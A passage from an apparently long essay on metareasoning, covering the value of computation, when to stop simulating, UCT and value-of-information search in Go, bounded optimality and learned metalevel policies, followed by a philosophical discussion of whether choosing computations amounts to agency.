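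Before any simulations, this comes to 1/2, so the two options look equally good. If the program runs one simulation and it succeeds, the expected rate rises to 2/3 and the program takes the second option. If the simulation fails, the rate falls to 1/3 and the program takes the certain 0.5. Each result has a probability of one half, so the expected payoff is

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12

This is 1/12 more than the payoff without simulating. The simulation is therefore worth running if it costs less than 1/12, or about 0.083.

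Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the program's payoff and the first one succeeds. A second success would raise the expected success rate to 3/4, and the program would still take the second option. A failure would bring the rate back to 1/2, making the two options equal again. The second simulation therefore gains nothing by itself, so a program that considers only the next simulation stops simulating here.

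Stopping after one simulation is a mistake, because a second can make a third worthwhile. If the first simulation succeeds, the second has a one in three chance of failing, which would leave the options level. A third simulation would then raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.55, a net gain of 0.04 after deducting 0.01 for running it. The one in three chance of that gain is worth about 0.013, which is more than the 0.01 deducted for the second simulation. The same figures apply if the first simulation fails. In this problem, the myopic program always stops after one simulation, while the optimal policy always runs at least two.

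After five successes in a row, the program should stop simulating. The expected success rate is now 6/7, and even a failure would only lower it to 3/4, so one more simulation can't change the choice. Its immediate value is therefore −0.01, the amount deducted for running it. A longer run of simulations wouldn't help either, because there is only a 1 in 64 chance that the true rate is below one half. Even learning the exact rate would gain only about 0.001 on average, a tenth of the deduction for a single simulation.

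### How long to go on

The value of perfect information, meaning the value of being told the exact truth, also limits how long the optimal policy can run. Hay and colleagues prove that the policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. Computing cannot improve the decision more than perfect information would, so a policy whose computations subtracted more than that on average would do worse than stopping at once. At the start of the example, perfect information is worth 0.125, because it would raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.625. Each simulation subtracts 0.01, so the optimal policy runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

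In this example, the optimal policy also never runs more than 22 simulations. After n simulations, one more can add at most 0.25/(n + 3) by itself. This limit is 1/12 at the start and falls to 0.01 after 22 simulations. From then on, no single simulation can add more than the program loses by running it. Hay and colleagues also prove that if the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that could follow it, the optimal policy stops too. This rules out continuing for the combined benefit of several simulations.

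With a maximum in hand, it is easy to find the optimal policy by working backwards. There are only 276 possible tallies of successes and failures with 22 simulations or fewer. The program stops at all the tallies that add up to 22. For each tally of 21, it compares stopping with running one more simulation, then does the same for the tallies of 20, and so on. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses the same method for systems that can refine an answer a limited number of times. If W_d is the value of the answer after d refinements and F_d is the value of continuing optimally from there, then

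F_d = max{W_d, F_(d+1) − c}

Suppose an answer is worth 0.60 now, 0.60 after one refinement and 0.70 after two, and each refinement uses computation worth 0.03. The first refinement alone doesn't improve the answer, but doing both gives a net value of 0.64, so the system should continue. The formula leaves out computation already used, since the system can't get it back.

For the same reason, some optimal policies have no fixed limit on the number of simulations. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option is again worth 0.5, but the other's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If each simulation reduces the net payoff by 0.006, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. Two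 simulations cancel each other out with probability 4/9 (the paper's figure of 1/3 appears to be a slip). The policy stops with probability 1, after 3.6 simulations on average, but about once in 3,300 attempts it is still undecided after 20. Those 20 simulations have reduced the net payoff by 0.12, although perfect information was worth only 0.083 at the start. But the program is in the same position as when it started, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile now.

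The myopic rule runs a computation only when the optimal policy would also run one, but it often stops too early. In tests with 25 options, it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so reducing the penalty for each simulation hardly improved its results. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy as a compromise. It considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time. It performed best of the policies they compared in that test, and the work needed to calculate it grows only in proportion to the number of options.

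Researchers still use the myopic rule because it needs little calculation. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies it inside a world model learned by a neural network. The network can update each predicted step of a candidate plan up to four times. A small added component estimates how much the next update would improve the prediction, and the updates continue while this estimate is above a threshold.

Treating the penalty for each computation as fixed is also a simplification. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) considers programs that gather information by querying outside tools. Queries take longer when the network is busy, and delay becomes more harmful as it accumulates, so the best time to stop depends on current conditions as well as on what the program has learned.

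### Simulated moves and real ones

Monte Carlo tree search, a method that made computers much stronger at the board game Go, also has to choose its computations. It assesses a move by playing out many simulated games that begin with it. The standard rule for choosing which moves to simulate, called UCT, comes from the mathematics of slot machines, or bandits. For each move, it calculates

average result + √(κ ln N / 2n)

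Here N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n is the number that tried this move, and κ is a constant that controls how much the rule explores. The second term shrinks as a move accumulates simulations, so it favours moves that few simulations have tried. UCT picks the move with the highest total, goes to the resulting position, and repeats the calculation there.

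Hay and colleagues argue that this rule solves a different problem from the optimal metalevel policy. A gambler who tries an unpromising slot machine to learn more about it loses money, which is a good reason to avoid machines that have paid badly. A program uses the same computing time whether it simulates a terrible move or a brilliant one. The bandit rule therefore examines weak-looking moves too rarely. It also has no criterion for when to stop, because it comes from a theory in which the gambler keeps playing forever.

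Another difference is that the value of examining one option depends on what the others are worth. Suppose option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B either 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in both cases. Option C has a known, fixed value. Finding out the exact value of A or B reduces the value the program ends up with by 0.2. If C is worth 0, the program should look at A first, because B already has the best average and even its lower value is better than C. If C is worth 1, the program should look at B first, because it can now switch to C if B turns out badly. The best choice changes even though A and B stay the same, so the program can't decide what to examine by scoring each option separately. In the classic bandit problem, by contrast, a theorem by John Gittins shows that the gambler can score each machine on its own record alone and always play the one with the highest score.

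Hay and colleagues tested their approach in Go on a 9×9 board, using a modified version of the program Pachi. At the first move of each simulation, their version picked the move with the highest estimated value of information. It stopped searching when no simulation seemed worth more than a fixed threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. Its opponent was the same program using UCT throughout. The two versions played 1,000 games at each setting, with allowances from 5,000 to 15,000 simulations per move. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of its games. The advantage was largest in the middle of the range, because stopping early leads to poor moves when the allowance is very small, and saved simulations add little when it is very large.

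A result of 64% over 1,000 games is far better than luck would produce, but it is not a pure test of the theory. Some of the advantage came from carrying over unused simulations, and Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by trying different values. Their program also still used UCT after the first move of each simulation, because they had no better method for the rest of the tree. They report that the advantage was even larger when neither program could reuse simulations from earlier moves. That condition is closer to the theory's assumptions, though it is somewhat unfair to Pachi.

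Tuisov has since worked out how UCT relates to the value of computation. The ideal rule would value each simulation by how much it might improve the final choice of move, including through later simulations. UCT simplifies this rule in three steps. It looks only one simulation ahead, then treats each position as a separate search for the best move there, regardless of the effect on the final choice, and finally replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. These simplifications make UCT quick to calculate, and its connection to the ideal rule explains why it works as well as it does. But UCT no longer accounts for how much a simulation could improve the final choice, so it may run simulations to compare two closely matched replies when the result won't affect the move the program plays.

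### The cost of choosing how to choose

Working out which computation is worth running is itself a computation. If it takes longer than the search it is meant to shorten, the system would have done better to search without it. If the system also tries to work out how much effort to put into this choice, that takes computation too, and the same problem recurs.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues examine the problem for systems whose surroundings change while they think, such as a Mars rover making plans as a sandstorm approaches. In their model, the system can either follow its current plan for one step or spend that step improving the plan while the world changes. They prove that the time needed to find the best combination of thinking and acting is at most polynomial in the time the planner would take. But choosing when to think still takes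 appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, and their method may need to run the planner to the end before it can set up the choice, when there is no planning left to decide about. They conclude that if the system must also divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, it faces an endless series of problems that require more and more computation.

The economist Reinhard Selten made a similar argument about people. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) presents it as a proof that nobody with limited time can optimise an unfamiliar decision, because every level of deciding how to decide takes some time and there are infinitely many levels. The conclusion depends on how the time changes from one level to the next. If each level took half as long as the one below it, the total would be only twice the time taken by the first.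 But higher levels need not take less time, and the analysis by Lin and colleagues suggests that they can take more.

One practical answer is to end the series at a level where the calculation takes little time. Horvitz and Breese divide the total time into the time spent solving the problem, the time spent planning how to solve it, and a small constant for working out the best division between the first two. The constant is small because the division comes from a formula. In the example with a thinking time of 9.16 seconds, they allow 0.01 seconds for the formula. But somebody must first find out how quickly the answers improve, and the system must rely on that finding without checking it each time.

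Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), go further and change what has to be optimal. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the best move immediately, which no computer can do. A metalevel-rational player would choose the best possible sequence of computations before each move, but finding that sequence may be harder than finding the move. They propose instead that we ask for the best program that a given machine can run. In their notation,

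l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over all the programs that will run on machine M, and V is a program's expected performance in the environments E. They call a system that runs such a program bounded-optimal. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected score in chess tournaments, even though nobody knows which. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always possible to meet, since it only compares programs that the machine can run.

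Suppose a letter-sorting machine must read each address before the next letter arrives. It has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter arrives after exactly ten seconds, the best program runs the 7-second method every time and scores 0.7. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, the 7-second method finishes in time for three letters out of ten and scores 0.21 on average. The 5-second method finishes in time for half of them and scores 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. The best program therefore runs the 5-second method and never calculates the value of a computation, because the designer has already done so.

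This stops the regress inside the machine, but someone still has to find the program, and Russell and Subramanian expect that to be difficult for anything much more complex than their sorter. So they also define a looser standard, under which a program qualifies if it would do as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any rival does on the original machine. One way to meet this standard is to run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. If the system runs on a machine four times as fast, then whenever it is interrupted it already has an answer at least as good as the best program for that deadline would have produced on the original machine. The factor is four because earlier attempts can take up to half the time, and the next deadline in the series can be nearly twice as long as necessary.

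A fixed rule can also choose well among many computations. Route finders commonly use A*, which extends the partial route with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. A variant multiplies h by a weight, w. Tuisov shows that g + wh can put the partial routes in the same order as their myopic value of computation. The proof assumes that the program already has one complete route to improve on, that all extensions take the same amount of computation, and that errors in the estimates follow the same pattern for every route. It also assumes that extending a partial route reveals the best way to complete it, which is unrealistic because a single extension usually reveals only the next few junctions. Under these assumptions, a program may select the most valuable computation by adding two numbers for each partial route and picking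 the smallest total.

The other main answer to the regress is to learn a metalevel policy from experience. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for estimating the benefit of running a computation and then continuing optimally. This benefit usually lies between the computation's myopic benefit and the value of perfect information, both of which are much easier to calculate or estimate. The method takes a weighted average of these two and the value of perfect information about only the facts that the computation bears on, then subtracts a weighted penalty for running the computation. It finds good weights by trying different values on thousands of practice problems. The system then scores each available computation and runs the one with the highest score.

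On problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy came close to the optimal score. In choices among two to five options with unknown success rates, it scored 0.6535, which is 99.1% of the optimal 0.6596. The myopic rule scored 0.60, and a standard deep-learning method scored 0.58 despite more than five times as much training. The blinkered policy scored slightly higher than the learned one, at 0.6559, but it does not apply directly to planning a sequence of actions. On small planning problems, where the system chose which parts of a branching tree of rewards to inspect, the learned policy achieved 98.4% of the optimal score.

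A further test counted the time the policy took to choose against it. An emergency manager has 24 hours before a tornado arrives to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. A supercomputer can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers heavy damage. The learned policy took a few thousandths of a second to pick each simulation, which Callaway and colleagues counted as 3.6 seconds to be on the safe side. It still produced better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally between the cities.

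Looking only one step ahead fails completely in this scenario. Each city starts with a 10% chance of heavy damage, so leaving people in place has an expected loss of 2, and evacuation, with a loss of 1, is the default. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5% and the expected loss to 1, which only matches evacuation and gives no reason to change the decision. A second lowers the expected loss to 0.67, which makes staying the better choice. The myopic value of the first simulation is therefore zero for every city, even though running two simulations of the same city can be well worthwhile.

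The tornado test did not count training time, which makes sense only if the manager uses the same policy many times. Callaway and colleagues also acknowledge that their method requires an exact model of how each computation will change the system's beliefs, and that calculating the value of perfect information exactly becomes very slow when there are many unknown facts. Learning therefore moves much of the computation needed for metareasoning to an earlier stage, as bounded optimality does, and it is worthwhile only if future problems resemble the ones used in training.

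A learned policy can be simple enough for people to use. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) converted policies for gathering information into flowcharts that tell a person what to look up next and when to stop. In three large experiments, people who received the flowcharts planned better and made better decisions. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than training with feedback on performance. Someone who follows one of these flowcharts chooses computations using a policy that a machine discovered, without estimating the value of each computation.

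## The argument that choosing computations is agency

The theory of choosing computations has the same parts as the theory of choosing actions: options, costs, expected payoffs and policies. One could argue from this similarity that any system the first theory describes is an agent.

1. Anything that selects actions for their expected effect on a goal is an agent.
2. A computation that a system chooses from alternatives, at a cost, is an action.
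3. Some systems select computations for their expected effect on a goal.
4. So those systems are agents.

The conclusion follows if "action" means the same thing throughout. But the first premise is plausible because we think of actions such as moving a rook or lighting a boiler, which change something outside the system. The third premise concerns simulations, which change only what the system has worked out, so the second premise has to connect the two.

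Demski's comparison of a clever search to a missile gives the argument some support. The search can discard a bad candidate but can't recover the effort it spent on it, and in this sense it contains a controller. For example, a program that has time for 1,000 evaluations and uses 400 on a hopeless group of candidates has only 600 left.

How much this controller matters depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. If evaluations take almost none, the program can check every candidate and output the best, so the order in which it checks them makes no difference. If they take so much that the program can't run any, it has to commit to one candidate using only what it already knows, which Demski counts as pure control.

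The controller may even plan by running its own search. Some algorithms build a statistical model of where good candidates probably lie. They don't usually search this model thoroughly, but Demski notes that doing so can be worthwhile when evaluating a candidate takes a lot of time or computation. Suppose an engineer wants the best shape for a wing, and simulating one shape takes a day. A program could use its model to compare possible sets of test shapes and pick the set whose results would best guide the final choice. This would be planning in the ordinary sense, because the program would be predicting the consequences of its own computations and choosing by those predictions.

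### Whether a computation is an action

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thinking is something people do. The standard account of action is causal. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, holds that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. When someone acts for that reason, the attitude and the belief cause the action. This causal condition matters because people can have one reason for doing something but do it for another. I may want the room lit and know that the switch will light it, yet flip the switch only to find out whether it is stuck.

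One event can also have several descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, and it is his action because he did it intentionally under at least one of these descriptions. If I deliberately empty a cup of coffee, believing it is tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, though it would not be if you had jogged my arm and made me spill it.

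Davidson thinks the most basic actions are bodily movements, in a generous sense that covers "mental acts like deciding and computing". He sets mental acts aside as difficult cases, but says that miscalculating a sum is an action, because the person intentionally calculated, though the result was wrong. His account therefore allows a computation to be an action, at least when a person performs it.

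The Go program that Hay and colleagues modified has something like the right causal structure. It has an objective, which resembles a favourable attitude, and an estimate that a particular simulation would serve that objective, which resembles a belief. The estimate causes the program to run the simulation. It is harder to say whether a stored number can be a belief. Davidson held that attributing beliefs to someone involves judging them by standards of rationality, and those standards have little to apply to in a program whose only possible beliefs are about Go. McCarthy's standard for belief was lower, since he attributed beliefs even to thermostats.

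The right kind of cause is also not always enough. Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, a survey of the subject, repeats Davidson's example of a climber who intends to drop his partner. The intention makes him so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope. His intention caused the fall, but he didn't drop his partner intentionally. Something similar could happen in a program if a very high estimate overflowed its memory location and the resulting error happened to start the simulation that the estimate favoured. Peacocke rejects the causal theory partly because of such cases. She also argues that an intention sets the person's own standard for success or failure. The Go program has a standard too, but its designers supplied it.

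A more radical objection is that most human thinking isn't action. In *Mental ballistics*, Strawson (2003) argues that someone who wants to imagine a pink elephant can only specify the image and wait for it to arrive. He compares this to darts, where the throw is an action but the dart's entering the board is not. He thinks deliberation is similar, because the considerations for and against simply come to mind. He allows that we can prepare, by setting our minds to a problem or dragging our attention back when it wanders, and that we can stop.

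This is less damaging to the argument than it looks. Once the Go program has started a simulation, the simulation runs to its end without further intervention. The program chooses only which simulation to start and when to stop running simulations, and these choices resemble the few mental acts that Strawson accepts. If we apply his division to machines, we should amend the second premise so that the action is starting the computation, not everything that then happens in it. The argument works just as well with this change.

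Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, doubts that Strawson can count even those few acts as actions. Setting one's mind to a problem involves picturing key words and rehearsing inferences, which are the kinds of events that Strawson says merely happen. The same reasoning would rule out bodily action, because someone who reaches for a glass doesn't choose the exact path of the hand or the order in which the muscles contract. The Go program is in the same position, because the estimate it uses to select a simulation comes from a calculation that also just runs.

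Wu's solution is that people control the features of an action that they intend, and the other features are automatic. A pianist intends to play a certain piece, and after enough practice the fingering is automatic. Wu describes action as solving a problem of selection. A mathematics student in an exam remembers thousands of propositions and could do many things with each. Her intention to solve the exam problem leads her to choose one axiom and use it in a proof rather than in a song about set theory. A program that could run thousands of simulations faces a similar selection problem, and its objective influences which ones it runs. The program lacks only an intention, unless its objective can play the same role.

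Strawson's demand for control may also be too strict. Strawson objects that we can make a thought occur only by doing something else. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, replies that this rules out too much, including the mental acts that Strawson accepts. Seli compares thinking to starting a washing machine, which determines how the clothes tumble even though nobody knows in advance how they will. Someone who needs to divide 1,216 by 8 doesn't yet know that the answer is 152.

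A review of the essay collection *Mental Actions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a puzzle about how anyone can aim at a thought, since doing so seems to require having thought it already. The value of computation gives a precise answer for programs. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) notes that a program would gain nothing if it had to run every computation to find out which one to run. It needs to predict their effects, perhaps from records of earlier computations. In the example with an unknown success rate, the program knows before simulating how a success or a failure would change its estimate, so it can select the simulation for its expected effect without knowing which will happen.

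Defenders of mental action disagree about which mental events qualify. According to Seli, Christopher Peacocke counts judging, deciding, calculating and reasoning. In *Mental Action and Self-Awareness*, Peacocke argues that we are aware of our mental actions in the same distinctive way that we are aware of our bodily actions. The philosophy blog post *Mental actions* accepts that many mental processes are like actions but denies that decisions are. Alfred Mele thinks that remembering is never an action, though trying to make oneself remember can be. For example, he tries to recall what he ate on a certain day by asking himself what else he did that day. Mele's distinction fits a program that chooses its computations. The program can choose to run a simulation that may show that one option is better than another, but it cannot choose that result.

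Joëlle Proust's account of mental action fits such programs best. *A plea for mental acts* describes mental action as the capacity to reach desired mental states by monitoring one's own mental processes. This ties it to metacognition, the ability to evaluate one's own cognitive performance. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Proust hypothesises that the mind contains comparators, which predict the course of a mental action and check the prediction against what happens. In *The philosophy of metacognition* (2014), she argues that self-evaluation rests on informational processes and doesn't derive from the ability to attribute thoughts to minds. If she is right, a system can monitor its own thinking without a concept of mind. DeepJEPA's small component, which estimates how much another update would improve a prediction, would then be a primitive counterpart to the feeling that one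 is about to remember a name.

Proust also defends mental acts against Gilbert Ryle's objection that they lead to an infinite regress. If an act is mine only because I chose it, and choosing is an act, then I must have chosen to choose, and so on. A program that selects computations avoids the regress because its highest level follows a rule that the program did not select. If an action had to come from a choice that was itself chosen, no program could act, and probably no person could either.

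Another difficulty is whether the agent, or only a part of it, chooses the computations. Antonia Peacocke distinguishes mental action, which a whole person performs, from mental activity, which can take place in a part of a person. When the visual system combines a colour and a shape into one object, the person neither controls the process nor is responsible for it. The selection of simulations inside a chess engine may likewise be activity in a part, if we take the agent to be the whole program rather than the controller.

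### Internal and external actions

Engineers often call computations actions without settling whether a system that chooses them is an agent. Sezener divides an agent's actions into external ones, such as opening a door, and internal ones, such as writing data to memory or strengthening a connection between neurons. Computations are internal actions that may help the agent choose better external ones. Treating the two alike makes sense for a mobile robot, because computing and moving use the same battery and the same time.

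They differ in how they come to be worth anything. Opening a door can be worthwhile in itself, whereas a computation has value only if it changes a later action for the better. Suppose a chess program rates move A at 0.6 and move B at 0.5. More search raises A to 0.8 and leaves B alone. The highest rating is now 0.2 higher, but the program would have played A anyway, so the search made no difference to the move. If the search had instead raised B to 0.7, the program would have switched and gained 0.1. The commonly used measure, which Sezener compares with a simpler one, captures this:

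E[max_a Q′(a) − Q′(a₀)]

Here Q′ gives the ratings after the computation, a₀ is the action the program would have chosen without it, and E is the average over the possible results. The simpler measure is the average rise in the highest rating. For computations about the immediately available options, the two measures agree if each option's present rating equals the average of its possible ratings afterwards.

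The two measures can give different results when a system can alter its ratings directly. Sezener's example is Aesop's fable, in which out-of-reach grapes come to seem sour. A program that could rewrite its ratings would do very well on the simpler measure by rating everything highly, but it would play no better. If we want the goal in the third premise to be a better decision, the system has to select computations for their effect on what it will choose, not on how good its options look.

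Some philosophers have held that thinking depends on outward action in a similar way. Stuart Hampshire, whom Antonia Peacocke quotes, called mental action a "shadowy and parasitic" version of outward action. On his view, silently agreeing with a claim is like holding back from agreeing aloud. This would count against the first premise, because a system with no outward actions would have nothing for its internal actions to be versions of.

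### What else an agent might need

According to the first premise, any system that selects actions for a goal is an agent. Many people would add that an agent must be in contact with a world. The value of computation partly supports this requirement, since a computation is worthless unless some later choice depends on it, but that choice may only be which answer to print. Requiring contact at the time of acting also seems too strict, because a paralysed mathematician who works out a proof and can tell nobody about it is still an agent. A defender of the requirement could reply that the mathematician developed her abilities by acting on things and seeing what happened.

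*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) builds a theory on this idea. Räz argues that an agent must control its actions, which requires owning the mechanism that produces them, and that the only way to own the mechanism is to acquire it by learning. It isn't enough for present behaviour to depend on the past. On this view, people aren't agents at birth but become agents by "pushing the world" and finding out how it pushes back.

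Räz illustrates the thesis with a simple learning program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow, then steps left or right. The defender blocks the attack by moving to the same place, but at first the arrows mean nothing to it. A network of possible steps, each with a certain probability, connects what the program perceives to what it does. Rewards for successful blocks change these probabilities, and control gradually passes from the designers to the program. Nothing in the program represents a reason or an intention, and Räz doesn't think this thin kind of agency requires such representations.

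If agency requires learning, a hand-written value-of-information search isn't an agent, however well it chooses. The policy that Callaway and colleagues trained on thousands of practice problems is a better candidate. But someone could copy its learned weights into a new program that has never practised. The two would then select the same computations in every situation, so it would be odd to call only one of them an agent when predicting their behaviour. Their different histories might matter more to someone deciding whether the designer or the program should be held responsible for a mistake.

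Another common requirement for agency is that the system has a goal of its own. On Antonia Peacocke's account, people impose the standard of success on themselves, whereas a chess engine gets its objective from a programmer. The contrast is only partial, because people don't choose most of their goals from scratch either. Räz thinks people's reasons become their own through what they learn. A system that could revise its objective based on experience might meet this requirement, but in the formal theory of choosing computations, the objective stays fixed while the system decides what to compute.

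The persistence requirement is easier to satisfy, at least in a small way. During a search, each choice depends on the results so far, and a program may run a simulation that is unhelpful by itself because it makes a later one worthwhile. But the whole search can finish within fifteen seconds, and the program may then clear its memory. This is too brief for anyone who thinks agents must have projects that last for days.

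These requirements show that the argument's conclusion concerns only a thin kind of agency. Someone can accept it without accepting that the system learns, has its own goals, or continues to pursue them over time. The requirements don't refute the argument, because "agent" has no single correct definition.

### Acting as if weighing consequences

The third premise is ambiguous, because a system can select a computation "for" its expected effect in two ways. The system may contain an estimate of the effect that causes the selection, as in the program Hay and colleagues built, which estimates how much each simulation would improve its move. Or it may follow a rule that contains no such estimate, but that a designer chose or training produced because the rule has good effects.

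Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter belongs to the second kind. When letters arrive at unpredictable times, the best program always runs the 5-second method. The designer worked out the good reason for this, and the sorter makes no such calculation. Similarly, under Tuisov's assumptions, weighted A* extends the same partial route as a program that calculates the myopic value of each extension, although weighted A* only adds two numbers. Davidson distinguished having a reason to do something from doing it for that reason, and the same distinction applies to running a computation.

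Changing the stakes is one way to tell the two kinds apart. If each simulation requires twice the resources, or a mistake about one option becomes ten times as harmful, a program that calculates the value of each computation will immediately make different choices, provided it has the new figures. The sorter will keep using its 5-second method until someone replaces it. Many systems fall between the two. For example, Callaway and colleagues' learned policy accounts for the resources each computation uses, but its weights suit only problems like those it was trained on.

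The third premise would exclude a good deal of human thinking if it required an explicit estimate of value. Someone trying to remember a holiday may feel that a recollection is wrong and try again, without estimating what another attempt is worth. Arango-Munoz and Bermudez distinguish reflective control of mental processes from automatic control through feelings, and they argue that remembering is an action when feelings of this sort control it. The chess players studied by Russek and colleagues also needed only to behave roughly as if they had weighed the benefits of thinking. Perhaps such feelings contain a crude estimate of value. If they don't, the premise has to be read loosely to include people who ration their thinking very well, and the letter sorter then satisfies it too.

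### A ladder of programs

The argument is easier to judge when we apply it to particular programs. A classical fixed-order search, for example, never selects a computation, because nothing it discovers can change the order. The argument therefore doesn't apply to it.

A routine can estimate the area under a curve by approximating the curve with straight lines and adding more lines where they are needed. For √x between 0 and 1, the exact area is 2/3. A single line from end to end gives 0.5, and two lines that meet on the curve at x = 0.5 give about 0.604. The routine then splits each half again to see how much its estimate changes. The estimate changes by about 0.037 for the left half and only 0.003 for the right, because the curve bends most sharply near zero. The routine treats these changes as estimates of the remaining error. It keeps splitting the piece with the largest estimated error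 until the total is small enough.

This routine chooses among possible splits, each of which takes time, and picks the one with the largest expected reduction in error. It therefore selects computations for their expected effect on something that looks like a goal, though it doesn't weigh the benefit of a split against the time it takes. On a loose reading of the premises, this makes a standard piece of numerical software an agent. Few people would accept this, and those who would are probably no longer using the word "agent" to mark a distinction that matters to anyone.

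UCT seems clearly more like an agent than the area routine does. It contains a model of the game, simulates an opponent's replies, and outputs a move. But it chooses computations imperfectly because, as Hay and colleagues pointed out, it examines weak-looking moves too rarely. The area routine, by contrast, concentrates its computations where they will improve the answer. If choosing computations well were what made a program an agent, we might have to rank the area routine above UCT. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that UCT seems like an agent because it has an opponent and makes moves.

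A value-of-information search meets the premises on a strict reading, because its estimates of each simulation's value determine which one it runs. Sezener thinks the version by Hay and colleagues is still too simple, because it treats the available moves as slot machines with fixed payoffs. In a real game, a move's value to a player depends on how well the player will handle the positions that follow. A player short of time may reject a promising but complicated move because she won't be able to work it out. Sezener's methods partly account for this by estimating how later computations could improve the choices that follow a move.

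The highest level is a search that models and plans its own search. Demski's planner of test points is one example. Another is the program that, before it simulates an uncertain option, works out what to do at every tally it could reach in 22 simulations. Such a search chooses its computations by predicting their possible results, so it satisfies even those definitions of agency that require planning.

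Programs this thorough are rare, because planning the search can take more computation than it saves. Sezener compares the problem with adjusting the weights of a neural network. Random changes take little computation but are ineffective, and calculating the best next step is slow. Taking many rough steps often works best in practice. The program that most qualifies as an agent towards its own computations may therefore play chess poorly.

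The usual reply to the case of the area routine is that agency comes in degrees. On this view, the routine is an agent only to a tiny degree, because it responds to one kind of information and looks one step ahead, and a program that plans its whole search and adjusts to changes in the stakes is much more of an agent. This fits Demski's suspicion that controllers become agent-like before they contain a search, and Wu allows for degrees of control within a single human action.

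This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the conclusion. If almost every program that adapts its own calculations is an agent to some degree, we learn very little about whether to trust or monitor a system from knowing that it is an agent. We would also need to know how much of an agent it is, and UCT shows that a single scale isn't enough to measure this. A system can rank low for how it chooses computations and high for what it does with the results, or the other way round.

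### Agency towards computations and towards the world

Read strictly, the argument's premises establish that a system is an agent towards its computations, in the thin sense that the first premise describes, if it selects them because it estimates that they will improve its decision. It does not follow that the system is an agent towards anything else.

A chess engine can run the same search during a match and while analysing a finished game. It acts on something outside itself only during the match. Since it selects computations in the same way in both cases, that selection can't be what makes it act on the outside world.

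The program that plans up to 22 simulations is an even clearer case. It predicts what further simulations would show and how this would change its answer, but not what will happen once somebody reads the answer. Sezener's formula doesn't require predictions of that second kind, because its ratings can measure either whether an answer is correct or what an action will achieve.

The two kinds of agency are harder to separate when computing itself affects the outside situation. A robot that computes for another minute uses battery power and stays where it is. If a sandstorm is approaching a Mars rover, that minute may determine whether the rover reaches shelter. A rover that takes this into account is selecting computations partly for their effect on the world, and to do so it needs a forecast of the storm and an estimate of how far it can still travel. A stationary computer could choose its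 computations just as skilfully without either, using only a fixed penalty for each second of computation.

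## Agency as the best explanation of a system's behaviour

Read strictly, the argument from choosing computations covers only programs that contain an estimate of what a computation is worth. By contrast, Dennett (1981) holds in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour.

Daniel Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and we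 predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue what it wants.

In chess, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict an opponent's moves. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win can rule out the rest. This works whether the opponent is a person, a tree search, or a network that picks its moves in one pass.

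The intentional stance also works a little for clams, thermostats and even lightning, and Dennett sees no sharp line between real believers and things it is useful to treat as believers. But he thinks a thermostat's beliefs have hardly any content. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, and its "belief" is about a boiler only because someone has attached it to one. If we gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would work in fewer other settings, and its beliefs would become more specific as a result.

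A more cautious position treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes this position, arguing that the usefulness of ascribing agency to current AI systems is at least good evidence that they have it.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of stances into a calculation. A device description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. For a falling stone, the device description is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without tree search. "It wants to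 win" is a much shorter description of that network than a mechanical one, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

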